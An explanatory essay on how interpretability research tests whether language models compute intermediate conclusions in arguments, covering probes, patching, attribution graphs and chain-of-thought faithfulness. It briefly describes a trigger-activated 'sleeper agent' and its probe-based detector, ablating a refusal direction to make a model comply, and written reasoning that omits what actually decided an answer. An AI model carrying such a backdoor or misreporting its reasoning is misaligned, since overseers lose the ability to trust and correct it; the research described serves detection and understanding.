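# How language models represent and generate multi-step arguments

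## Arguments, language models and the tools for looking inside them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. When a user asks it to defend a claim, it usually produces prose with the shape of an argument, in which some statements follow from earlier ones and a conclusion comes near the end. The network may have computed how those statements bear on one another, or it may have reproduced the look of arguments in its training text, and readers often cannot tell which from the output alone. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by measuring and altering the numbers inside a network while it runs. Many readers also perceive a person with intentions and a temperament behind such prose, and it is unclear what in the network, if anything, corresponds to that person.

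### The parts of an argument

In everyday English an argument is often a quarrel. Philosophers mean something narrower, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* defines as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. Here is a small one:

> The bridge is closed. The only other road to the port floods at high tide. High tide is at noon. So the noon delivery will be late.

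The first three sentences are premises and the last is the conclusion. The unstated claim that no road to the port is open at noon links them. This is an intermediate conclusion, a claim that follows from some premises and helps to support a further claim. Sanson's *Argument Analysis* lists intermediate conclusions and implicit premises among the basic concepts of the subject. The port argument also has implicit premises, namely that the delivery comes by road and that the driver did not set out early enough to beat the tide.

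The three premises support the conclusion jointly. If the bridge were open, the tide would not matter. Premises can also support a conclusion separately. For example, an added premise that the driver overslept would be a reason to expect a late delivery whatever the state of the roads.

A claim attacks an argument when it counts against a premise or against the step from the premises to the conclusion. "The bridge reopened this morning" attacks a premise. "The noon delivery comes by boat" attacks the last step, from shut roads to a late delivery. It doesn't count against any stated premise or the intermediate conclusion that the roads are shut.

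Not every group of statements is an argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and philosophers disagree about what makes the difference. Structural accounts define an argument by how its statements are related, while pragmatic accounts hold that structure alone isn't enough and also consider what somebody is using the statements to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes arguments as mental processes and their products, as acts of communication, and as abstract objects that exist independently of anyone's thinking or talking. The port text contains an argument in the abstract sense no matter what produced it, but the text alone cannot show whether a model that writes it also goes through an internal process that includes the intermediate step "no road is open at noon".

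### How a model produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network whose workings Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in a long survey of interpretability research. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that often runs to thousands. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the residual streams and adds the result back to them. Leaving out a normalisation step, the rule for layer ℓ is

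$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where *h* is the residual stream and *h′* is its value after the attention part of the layer has made its addition. Since layers only ever add, the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus a sum of contributions, and a researcher can ask what each component put in.

Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes a "query" vector for the current token and a "key" vector for that token and each one before it. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head copies from that key's position. At a token near the end of the port text, a head could copy information from "closed", "floods" and "noon". The model couldn't combine the premises without some transfer of this kind. The other part of the layer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron),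 transforms each position separately. Barez and colleagues associate it with recalling facts and producing new features.

Researchers understand a few of these components well, and the standard example is the induction head. If the text runs A B C A B, an early head copies information about each token to the position after it, and a later head uses those copies to find what followed B last time and raises the probability of C. This pair of heads is enough to produce the behaviour in a two-layer model without MLPs, though larger models do it in more complicated ways. The mechanism will continue any repeated passage, including an argument, without computing which claims support which.

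At the top of the stack, the network converts the last position's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "the noon delivery will be", most of the probability might go to "late" and some to "delayed" and "cancelled". The program then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Each run from the bottom of the stack to the top is called a forward pass, and a thousand-token essay takes about a thousand of them.

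The layers' computations depend on the network's weights, often billions of numbers set during training. Pretraining adjusts these weights on an enormous body of text so that the network gives more probability to the token that came next. Much of that text consists of people making arguments. The network can reduce its prediction error either by learning the relations between claims or by learning the phrases that tend to accompany those relations.

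Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which makes an output more likely when a person or an automatic grader scores it highly. Reasoning models go through more reinforcement learning, much of it on mathematical and programming problems where software can check the result, and they learn to write a long chain of thought before they answer. An ordinary model will also write out steps if the prompt asks for them, usually at less length. When the reward depends only on the final answer, it doesn't directly require the written steps to match the computation behind that answer, so researchers have to test the steps for faithfulness.

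### Where a step can happen

A model can infer a further claim from premises within a single forward pass or by writing out the step. In *Opening the Black Box*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) call reasoning implicit when it stays within the model's hidden activations and explicit when the model puts it into words.

Suppose the text so far is the three premises followed by "So the noon delivery will be". In the implicit case, some middle layer combines the information about the bridge, the flooding and the hour into a vector that represents "no road is open at noon", and later layers use that vector to give "late" a high probability. The model never writes the intermediate conclusion. In the explicit case, the model writes "That leaves no open road at noon" before it mentions the delivery, and on later passes attention can draw on that sentence as it would on any premise.

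A model's depth limits the implicit route, because information only moves upwards within a pass and a chain of steps that depend on one another has to fit into the available layers. Pan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) that a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve certain problems in which the number of consecutive steps grows with the input, such as deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. They also cite experiments in which models with fewer than a certain number of layers failed at particular multi-step tasks.

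Writing a token gets around this limit because the top layer's output returns to the bottom layer as new input. The written steps then act as an external memory. Pan and colleagues cite as one piece of evidence the "iteration head", which Cabannes and colleagues described in 2024. In a counting task, this attention head uses "Step 4" in the model's earlier output to produce "Step 5".

In practice the two routes mix. Forward passes also produce the sentence "That leaves no open road at noon", and they may already have represented its claim, or even the final "late", before the sentence's first word appeared. So a written intermediate conclusion is weak evidence about where the model computed it.

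### Features, probes and interventions

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes language models harder to interpret. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts must share neurons. Researchers therefore work with features, which are most often directions in the space of activations. They measure how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of its direction with the activation vector. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if it correlates with a concept and changing it also changes the model's behaviour in the way the concept would suggest. They treat the idea that concepts lie along straight directions as an approximation that holds in some settings, since there are well-documented counterexamples.

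A **probe** is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. For the port argument, she might write a few thousand short scenarios, half with at least one road open at the stated hour and half with none. She might then record the residual stream at the full stop after the last premise and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. High accuracy on new scenarios means that the activations contain the information. The more flexible the probe, the less its accuracy shows about the model, because a flexible classifier can fit almost anything. To account for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) also trained the same probe on random labels and measured how much better it did on the real ones.

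A probe is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for a "sleeper agent", a model with a harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt, such as the year 2024, switches on. MacDiarmid's group derived a direction from generic pairs of statements in which the model answered yes or no when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. The direction scored above 99% at distinguishing triggered prompts from ordinary ones, where guessing would score 50%, although the data used to derive it included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. A safety filter can use this direction regardless of why it separates the two groups so well.

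To learn what an activation does, researchers have to change it. In **patching**, they replace an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run and let the rest of the computation continue. The effect of a component *S* on an input *x* is

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]}))$$

where *f* is the model, *h̃* the substituted activation, and *M* some measure of the output, for instance the score of "late" minus the score of "punctual". Take the port text, and a second version in which high tide is at six. The second version leaves a road open at noon, so the delivery should arrive on time. If copying one activation from the six o'clock run into the noon run makes "late" much less likely, the output depended on something at that layer and position. Patching of this kind says little about what the something was. It could be the intermediate conclusion,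 or merely the time of the tide on its way to being used elsewhere.

**Steering** adds a direction *v* to an activation, *h* + α*v*, with α setting the strength. A common recipe for *v* is to average the activations over examples of one behaviour and subtract the average over examples of its opposite. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction of this sort for refusal, and by adding or removing it they could make a chat model refuse or comply. **Ablation** is the removal. For a direction *w* it subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

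$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

A large change in the output is evidence that the direction mattered. An unchanged output is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere and use that instead. Barez and colleagues stress that even when steering succeeds, the added vector may still have disturbed several features at once, or produced the expected behaviour by a path that the model does not normally take.

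These methods test one place or one direction at a time. A **transcoder** gives a broader view. It is an auxiliary network that predicts an MLP's output from the same input, using a large set of features, only a few of which are active on any given text. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, label these features by looking at the texts that activate them most and the words they make more or less likely. Researchers can compute an **attribution graph** from the features active on a single prompt, with an edge wherever one feature directly raised or lowered another's activation on the way to the output. An ideal graph for the port text would run from flooding, noon and the closed bridge to a feature for blocked access, and from there to "late".

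*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed graphs so far. The researchers used a set of 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes. They treat each graph as a hypothesis about the original model, because the graph describes a stand-in built from transcoder features, with "error nodes" to make up whatever the features miss. To test the hypothesis, they suppress or boost a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

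The stand-in can be a rough approximation of the original model. In a companion paper to the Haiku study, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with its transcoder version. According to Barez and colleagues, without the corrections, the stand-in's most probable next token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. The graphs also take the attention pattern of the original run as given, so they show what information moved between positions but not why. This limits their use for studying arguments, because models bring separate premises together largely through attention. In addition, most methods of this family explain the choice of a single token, while even a short written argument has a few hundred. A newer method, the Jacobian lens, translates an activation into the words it makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later.

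### Information that is present and information that the model uses

Much of the disagreement about what models compute arises because a probe may extract information from an activation that the model doesn't use. Hanna and Ameisen illustrate this with a hypothetical model that only ever prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe trained on the model's activations just after it prints 4 will always correctly predict that the number three places later is 10. A probe could predict the number twenty places later equally well.

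Yet the model need not have represented 10. It only has to add two to the last number to print the next one. The probe would still succeed, because the activation identifies the current number and the probe has learned which later number follows from it. If the model did hold a representation of 10 that would later cause it to print 10, replacing that representation with one of 50 should make it print 50 three places on, after still printing 6 and 8. A model that just adds two has no such representation to replace. For this reason, Hanna and Ameisen reserve the term "latent planning" for representations that cause a later word and also shape the text before it.

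The same problem applies to the port argument. By the end of the premises, the residual stream may well contain traces of "closed", "floods" and "noon". A flexible enough probe could combine those traces to predict that no road is open, and its accuracy would then measure the probe's own inference. Even a linear probe might have learned to detect a word that happens to be common in the scenarios with no open road.

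Experiments also support the worry. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which uses a probe to locate some information, removes it by ablation, and measures how the model's behaviour changes. According to the review of earlier work in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), they found that a probe's accuracy on a property does not necessarily reflect how much the property matters to the task. The change in behaviour means little unless the ablation removes all of the target information and nothing else.

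Part of a network can also affect a model's answer when probes recover little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested vision transformers, which treat regions of an image as tokens, on counting objects. In the middle layers, patching the tokens that covered the objects flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from those tokens, but patching them no longer affected the answer. These were image models doing a simple task, so the proportions may not carry over to language, but the results show that a failed probe doesn't prove that a model lacks some piece of information or that a part of the network plays no role.

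To show convincingly that a model has reached an intermediate conclusion, researchers therefore need a probe or feature to show what an activation contains, and an intervention to show that the content affects the output. Barez and colleagues describe a suitable intervention, the interchange intervention, which swaps activations between inputs chosen to agree or differ on one higher-level fact. In the port example, a researcher could use one text in which the bridge is open, so the model predicts an on-time delivery, and another in which snow has blocked every road. She would then copy an activation from the model's run on the snow text into its run on the open-bridge text. If "late" becomes likely, the activation carried something more general than the time of the tide.

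The activation might still have represented only the word "late". She can test this by changing how the text continues. If the activation represented "no road is open at noon", it should also make the model predict that a driver leaving the port at noon will have to wait, and it should not change the model's predictions about a delivery that comes by boat.

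## Three views of where an argument's structure comes from

Researchers disagree about what an experiment like the one with the snowbound roads would find in a model writing its own argument. Those who hold the reproduction view expect it to find little, because they think the model recombines forms of argument common in its training text. Those who hold the construction view expect it to find an internal representation of what the premises have established, which the model uses to work out what follows. On the separation view, the answer comes from many computations running in parallel, and the written argument is a partial account of them. The separation view can be true together with either of the others, because it is about how the text relates to the model's internal computation, while they are about where the argument's structure comes from.

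### Recombining familiar forms

The best-known case for reproduction starts from meaning. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the initials stand for natural language understanding), argue that a system whose only training is predicting strings of text cannot learn what the text means. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, its form. Meaning is then a relation

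$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

which pairs each expression *e* with the communicative intentions *i* that a speaker can use it to evoke, and to understand *e* is to recover *i*. Intentions concern things outside language, such as a window that somebody wants opened. A body of text contains only the expressions, so on this definition it lacks half of every pair.

Bender and Koller illustrate the point with a story. A and B, two English speakers, live on separate islands and chat by telegraph over an undersea cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and never sees the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit what came before. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult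 and asks how B got on with it. O has never connected "rope" or "coconut" with any object, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to do after similar messages, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has nothing useful to send, and A would discover the deception if A survived long enough to notice it.

Bender and Koller typed a plea like A's into a demonstration of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so the story has not held up well as a forecast of what models could write. Bender and Koller did consider whether a vast amount of text might be enough, but answered that people constantly have new things to say, so O would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This is the weakest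 step in the argument, because O might instead learn rules that produce suitable replies to messages it has never seen, and nothing in the story rules this out.

The story is also less conclusive about arguments than about words. O cannot know what a bridge is, but whether "no road is open at noon" follows from the port premises depends largely on how those sentences relate to one another, and O has seen many sentences in relation to one another. Bender and Koller allow that a network might learn a kind of "deep syntax" from form alone, such as graphs of the semantic dependencies between parts of a sentence, but they decline to call it meaning. Someone could therefore accept their account of meaning and still expect to find the intermediate conclusion inside the model.

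Another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments is closer to reasoning. Suppose developers train a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or sample inputs and outputs, and then ask it to run a program. Bender and Koller think the model couldn't have learned how, because the code doesn't contain information about what executing it does. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state the correct output for particular inputs. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner could get some of the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Written arguments resemble unit tests in that they state both premises and what follows from them, as a worked solution in a mathematics textbook does within a few lines.

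Experiments on the models of the time supported their suspicion. BERT, a Google model from 2018, had scored surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension. Niven and Kao (2019) added copies of the test items with one part negated, so that telltale words appeared equally often with right and wrong answers. BERT's score then fell to chance, apparently because it had learned which words accompany a correct answer.

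*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument from understanding text to producing it, though the paper is mainly about the social and environmental risks of large models. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to combine (hence "stochastic"), without reference to meaning. Bender and colleagues hold that there is no communicative intention behind the output, and no model of the world or of the reader's state of mind, because training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. They accept that transformers produce text that seems coherent over whole paragraphs, but they attribute the coherence to the reader.

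Critics have attacked both the description and its scope. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a forum post, objects that "stitching together" describes a Markov chain, which picks each word by looking up what tended to follow the last few. A transformer computes with everything in its context, through many layers of intermediate vectors. This is a fair point about the mechanism, but it doesn't show what the vectors represent. *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, a blog post, says that if the argument concerns systems trained only on string prediction, it no longer covers the leading models, which also learn from images and through reinforcement learning, and applying it to them goes beyond its premises. This works against the claim that current models cannot learn meaning even in principle, and Bender and Koller had already said that other kinds of training data could supply some. But it doesn't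 show that the newer models reason, because reinforcement learning that checks only final answers could equally well teach a model more tricks.

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* also describes a version of the view that doesn't depend on a theory of meaning. In this version, models lack the internal operations that make up reasoning, such as considering what would follow if a premise were false, even when their output looks exactly like a reasoner's. Interpretability experiments are directly relevant to this claim because researchers use them to look for those operations.

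The most developed recent form of the reproduction view replaces stored phrases with stored rules of thumb. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four models answer short sums such as 226 − 68. They found neurons that each respond to a crude pattern in the numbers. One of them is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Alone, it does little to identify the answer. But if a second neuron favours numbers ending in 8, the two together favour 158, 168 and 178, and a few more such neurons can pick out 158. About 1.5% of the neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to produce correct answers. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums.

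A model could produce the port argument in the same way. One rule might make "late", "cancelled" and "delayed" more likely whenever "closed" appears near a word for transport. Another might favour a word about time after "the noon delivery will be", and a third might favour a gloomy conclusion after gloomy premises. Together, these rules would produce "late" without the model representing the claim that no road is open at noon. They would still produce "late" if the closed bridge were on a different route.

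This version drops much of what people usually mean by parroting, because a bag of heuristics does compute and can answer sums that were not in the training text. Its proponents claim that the rules are narrow and that their success depends on new cases resembling old ones. Mitchell (2025), in *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent World Models in LLM*, is sympathetic to this view. She finds no strong evidence yet that large language models form abstract models of the world. For transformers trained on narrow domains such as board games, she accepts some evidence of such models, but also evidence that heuristics explain what these transformers can do. She adds that nobody has defined "world model" rigorously, and suggests asking which questions such a model should enable an agent to answer.

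### Computing what follows

Holders of the construction view often start from the training objective. For a text of *T* tokens, pretraining lowers the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The formula contains no term for reasoning. But imagine a body of text with many port arguments, in which the premises make the delivery late 60% of the time and punctual 40% of the time. A model that knows only the phrase "So the noon delivery will be" can do no better than give "late" a probability of 0.6 and "punctual" 0.4, and its average loss on that word is about 0.97 bits. A model that works out from the premises whether a road is open can give the right word a probability of 0.99, for a loss of about 0.015 bits. Training therefore favours any change to the weights that moves the model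 from the first state towards the second.

Training favours any rule that lowers the loss, including one that merely associates "closed" with "late", which would probably be easier to find. We can conclude only that training can favour computing what follows from the premises when cruder cues leave some of the loss unexplained. Such cases are a small share of all text, since grammar and topic are enough to predict most tokens.

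A second consideration is economy. Suppose a model has to complete sentences about the currency, language, capital and so on of the country that contains a given city. With *n* cities, *m* countries and *r* attributes, a model that stores every answer directly needs *n* × *r* associations. A model that first finds the country, and then the attribute of that country, needs only

$$n + m \times r$$

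For 5,000 cities, 200 countries and 20 attributes, storing each city's country and each country's attributes takes 9,000 associations, while storing every attribute for each city takes 100,000. A network has limited capacity, and developers often train with weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights and so favours solutions that work with small ones. The intermediate conclusion, here the name of the country, saves space because many later computations can use it.

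Experiments on small transformers fit this account. Pan and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues (2024), who trained transformers from scratch on symbolic reasoning tasks. The models first memorised their training examples. Much later, a more efficient circuit that combined facts gradually replaced the memorising one, and the models began to get new combinations right. This delayed transition, known as grokking, came sooner when the training data had a higher ratio of combined facts to basic facts.

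The same research gives reasons for caution about models trained on ordinary text. According to Pan and colleagues, Abramov and colleagues (2025) found that natural text often has too few combined facts to trigger the transition, and Yao and colleagues (2025) found that the data a model needs grows exponentially with the number of unwritten steps, although a well-ordered curriculum reduces the amount considerably. The economy argument is thus strongest for short chains on subjects that people write about often, and it gives little support to a case like a four-step inference about an obscure by-law.

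Defenders of construction also argue that a model's training task does not show what mechanism it uses. *Against LLM Reductionism* accepts some truth in calling models "just" autocomplete engines, but denies that a system trained to predict tokens must rely on rote memory. The usual example is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Mitchell (2025) recounts in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that the network was given 20 million sequences of tokens, with no information that they stood for moves on a board, and learned to produce legal moves almost perfectly. When researchers altered its internal record of the board, it produced moves that were legal on the altered board. Training on token prediction can therefore lead a network to build and use a representation of what the tokens describe. However, Othello has a small board and exact rules, and OthelloGPT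 had little else to learn.

The construction view has a strong and a piecemeal version, and much of the evidence bears on them differently. In the strong version, a model has a general mechanism for deriving a new claim from others, which it uses for ports, tax law and biology. In the piecemeal version, training produces separate mechanisms for separate kinds of problem. One might find the country a city is in and another might follow a chain of "is a" statements, but the model might not have one for road closures. Pan and colleagues cite a finding by Li and colleagues (2025) that favours the piecemeal version. In large-scale pretraining, the shift from memorising to generalising happened at different times for different subjects, which one wouldn't expect if a single general mechanism served them all.

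Lindsey and colleagues make the boldest claims for construction in a commercial model. They report that Claude 3.5 Haiku routinely takes several intermediate steps "in its head" before it produces a word, that it shows signs of planning ahead, and that its computations are highly abstract and carry over between very different contexts. The last claim leans towards the strong version. But they also call their cases existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in certain contexts without guaranteeing that it operates in others, and they found shortcuts alongside the multi-step computation. Their evidence establishes piecemeal construction at most. The strong version also requires evidence that one mechanism serves unrelated subjects.

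### A partial account of a parallel process

Even if a model computes what follows from the premises, its written argument might not describe that computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that it usually doesn't, or at least not fully. They were responding to researchers' habit of treating chain of thought as a way of interpreting the model. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought did this.

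They set three conditions for a faithful chain. Its steps must be sound by the standards of the subject. Its conclusion must depend on those steps, so that replacing one with its negation would affect it. The chain must also disclose all the relevant causes of the answer, though they don't require a written sentence for every internal operation.

They doubt that models meet these conditions mainly because transformers compute in parallel. Within a layer, many heads and neurons operate at once, and a model can follow several routes to an answer at the same time. Given 24 ÷ 3, it might recall the result as a fact, recognise the numbers from the eight times table and carry out something like a division in a single forward pass. If asked to show its working, it may write out a long division. Text comes one sentence at a time and can follow only one of these routes. Barez and colleagues therefore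 describe a chain of thought as, at best, a "selective and often lossy projection" of the computation.

Different computations can project to the same text, just as solid objects of different shapes can cast the same shadow. In the port example, a model might reach "late" by combining the three premises, by associating closed bridges with lateness, by using a hint elsewhere in the prompt that the user expects bad news, or by all three at once. In every case it could write the same sequence from bridge to tide to delay, because that is how people write such arguments.

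Parallel routes also make it harder to test whether the written steps affect the answer. When a researcher deletes a step, another route may compensate (the hydra effect), so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the step had contributed nothing.

Much of the direct evidence for parallel routes comes from *How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024), which studied Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023, on puzzles about invented creatures. For example, given that lempuses are tumpuses, tumpuses are bright and Max is a lempus, the model had to work out whether Max is bright. Because the creatures are fictional, it couldn't answer from memorised facts. Several attention heads wrote the next word of the solution at the same time. Some took it from the question, some from the steps the model had already written, and a few from the worked examples at the start of the prompt. The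 same invented word could have a different role in those examples, so a word taken from them could be right for a bad reason.

The study also introduced the phrase "functional rift" for a change about halfway up the model's layers. Activations in the lower half still mostly reflect which words tend to go together in the pretraining text, while those in the upper half reflect what the prompt states. Heads that pass information between related creatures are in the lower half, and all the heads that write answers are at or above the midpoint. The rift is thus between early and late layers, not between the model's reasoning and its written account. Of the study's findings, only that of parallel routes supports the separation view. Barez and colleagues warn that results from a model of this size may not carry over to larger ones with different training.

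Parallelism within a forward pass also shows less than they suggest. When a problem has too many dependent steps for one pass, the model has to do some of the work through the tokens it writes, and across those tokens the computation is sequential too. Even a description that leaves out most of a process can be accurate about its main stages.

Zaman and Srivastava make a related objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They agree that turning distributed computation into a linear narrative must lose information, but they call the result incomplete and reserve "unfaithful" for something worse. On their account, a chain that omits one influence on the answer may still describe others correctly. Barez and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a causal chain, whose steps affect the answer, and a faithful one, which also discloses everything relevant. The practical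 disagreement is about which omissions matter. Leaving out the eight times table does no harm, but if a hint in the prompt decided the answer, a reader deciding whether to trust that answer needs to know about the hint, even if the other steps also contributed.

People who hold the separation view concede that writing out steps often improves a model's answer and that people can check those steps. For example, a doctor may use a textbook justification to check a diagnosis even if the model reached it by comparing the case with similar past cases.

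### Where the views overlap

Each of the three views fits part of one small example. Barez and colleagues describe a finding by Lindsey and colleagues that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining rough estimates of size with looked-up results. When asked how it did the sum, the model describes carrying the one, as a school textbook would. The explanation looks like reproduction, while the sum comes from learned parts working together, as in the piecemeal version of construction. On the separation view, we would expect this mismatch between the explanation and the method.

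The border between heuristics and piecemeal construction is also less sharp than proponents of either view suggest. Some of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found respond to only one of the two numbers and write a feature for later layers to use, without directly raising the score of any answer. That feature is already a small intermediate result. Whether such a result counts as an intermediate conclusion depends on how widely the model can use it. "No road is open at noon" counts if it passes the earlier tests with the departing driver and the boat, but it is hardly more than a rule of thumb if it affects only the word "late".

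A model can change its approach in the middle of a problem. *First Heuristic Then Rational (2024)* reports that language models rely more on heuristics at the start of a multi-step problem and later shift towards steps that lead to the goal. One of its problems asks how many apples Judy has and includes an irrelevant sentence about Judy's mother. A model that chose premises by the words they share with the question would tend to pick that sentence because it contains Judy's name, but the same model might choose relevant premises once fewer steps remained.

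Some combinations are impossible. If a model handles some class of arguments entirely with narrow rules, it uses no general mechanism for that class. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models (2025)* compares the most sceptical picture of models to Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in an enormous table. The paper argues that interpretability findings count against that picture. The findings count less against the view that models use a large bag of heuristics, which is now the best form of the reproduction view and the one that the table below assumes. Few of the researchers discussed here address all five questions, so some entries in the table extend their arguments to cases they did not consider.

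| Question | Reproduction | Construction | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model form intermediate conclusions that it doesn't write down? | Seldom. Shortcuts and narrow rules lead from the question to the answer. | Yes, and replacing one changes the answer. On the piecemeal version, only for kinds of problem common in training. | Often, but other routes run alongside, so removing one may change little. |
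| Does it plan later text in advance? | No. Each word follows from patterns in the words before it. | Yes, where a plan improves prediction, and the plan shapes the words that lead up to it. | Possibly. The model may settle the answer before it writes the steps that seem to lead there. |
| Does it represent logical relations between claims? | It represents words that accompany them, such as "so" and "however", and fails when the words mislead. | Yes, across different wordings. On the strong version, across unrelated subjects too. | Either way. "So" in the text need not mark a step in the computation. |
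| Do the written steps produce the answer? | They act as cues. A wrong step in a familiar form may work as well as a right one. | Yes, when the problem needs more steps than one forward pass allows. | In part. Some steps contribute, others don't, and the text omits other causes. |
| Does performance hold up on unfamiliar problems? | No. It falls as problems become less like the training text. | Yes on the strong version. On the piecemeal version, only where the model has learned the mechanisms that the problem needs. | No prediction about accuracy. The written account may be least reliable on complex problems. |

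## Unwritten intermediate conclusions

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably first identify the state as Texas. The model might do the same, or Dallas and Austin might have appeared together so often in its training text that one name directly makes the other more likely. We can't tell which from the text alone, because "Texas" is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

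Lindsey and colleagues computed an attribution graph for this prompt and found a two-step path. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated a group of features that make the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together made "Austin" more likely. To check the graph, they suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the capital-naming features, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the capital-naming features made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

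They also replaced Dallas with Oakland in the sentence, ran the model on it, and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A direct association between Dallas and Austin can't explain this, because Dallas was still in the prompt. When they tried places that aren't American states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer, so the second step may be partly specialised for states.

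The same graph contains a shortcut alongside the two-step path. The example comes from the set of prompts, about a quarter of those tried, on which the method gave satisfying insight. Even for these prompts, Lindsey and colleagues think the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The Dallas example therefore shows that a commercial model can reach and use an intermediate conclusion without writing it down, but it doesn't show how often this happens. To find out, researchers need a method they can apply to many prompts.

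### Reading words from the middle layers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced such a method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It improves on an older technique called the logit lens, which takes the residual stream at a middle layer and directly applies the model's last step, which turns a vector into scores for words. The logit lens works fairly well near the top of the network, but lower down it often produces gibberish because the layers that follow change the directions that encode information as well as adding new information.

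The J-lens corrects for this with an estimate of what the remaining layers usually do. Suppose a researcher adds a tiny amount to one of the numbers in the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t*. Later layers pass the change upwards and attention passes it to later positions, so the final vectors shift slightly at position *t* and at the positions *t′* after it. The Jacobian is a table of these shifts. It has one entry for each pair of a number she could nudge and a number that moves in response. Gurnee and colleagues computed it on a thousand passages of ordinary text and took the average over all passages and positions:

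$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right]$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own last step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here *W<sub>U</sub>* is the matrix that converts a final vector into a score for every token, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later in the text.

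The averaging matters because an activation can affect an output for reasons specific to one prompt. For example, a representation of a spider makes "eight" more likely if the question is about legs. Over a thousand unrelated passages, such effects mostly cancel out, leaving the activation's general tendency to make the model say "spider" when the word fits.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word at layers 22 to 24, before words for body parts replaced it.

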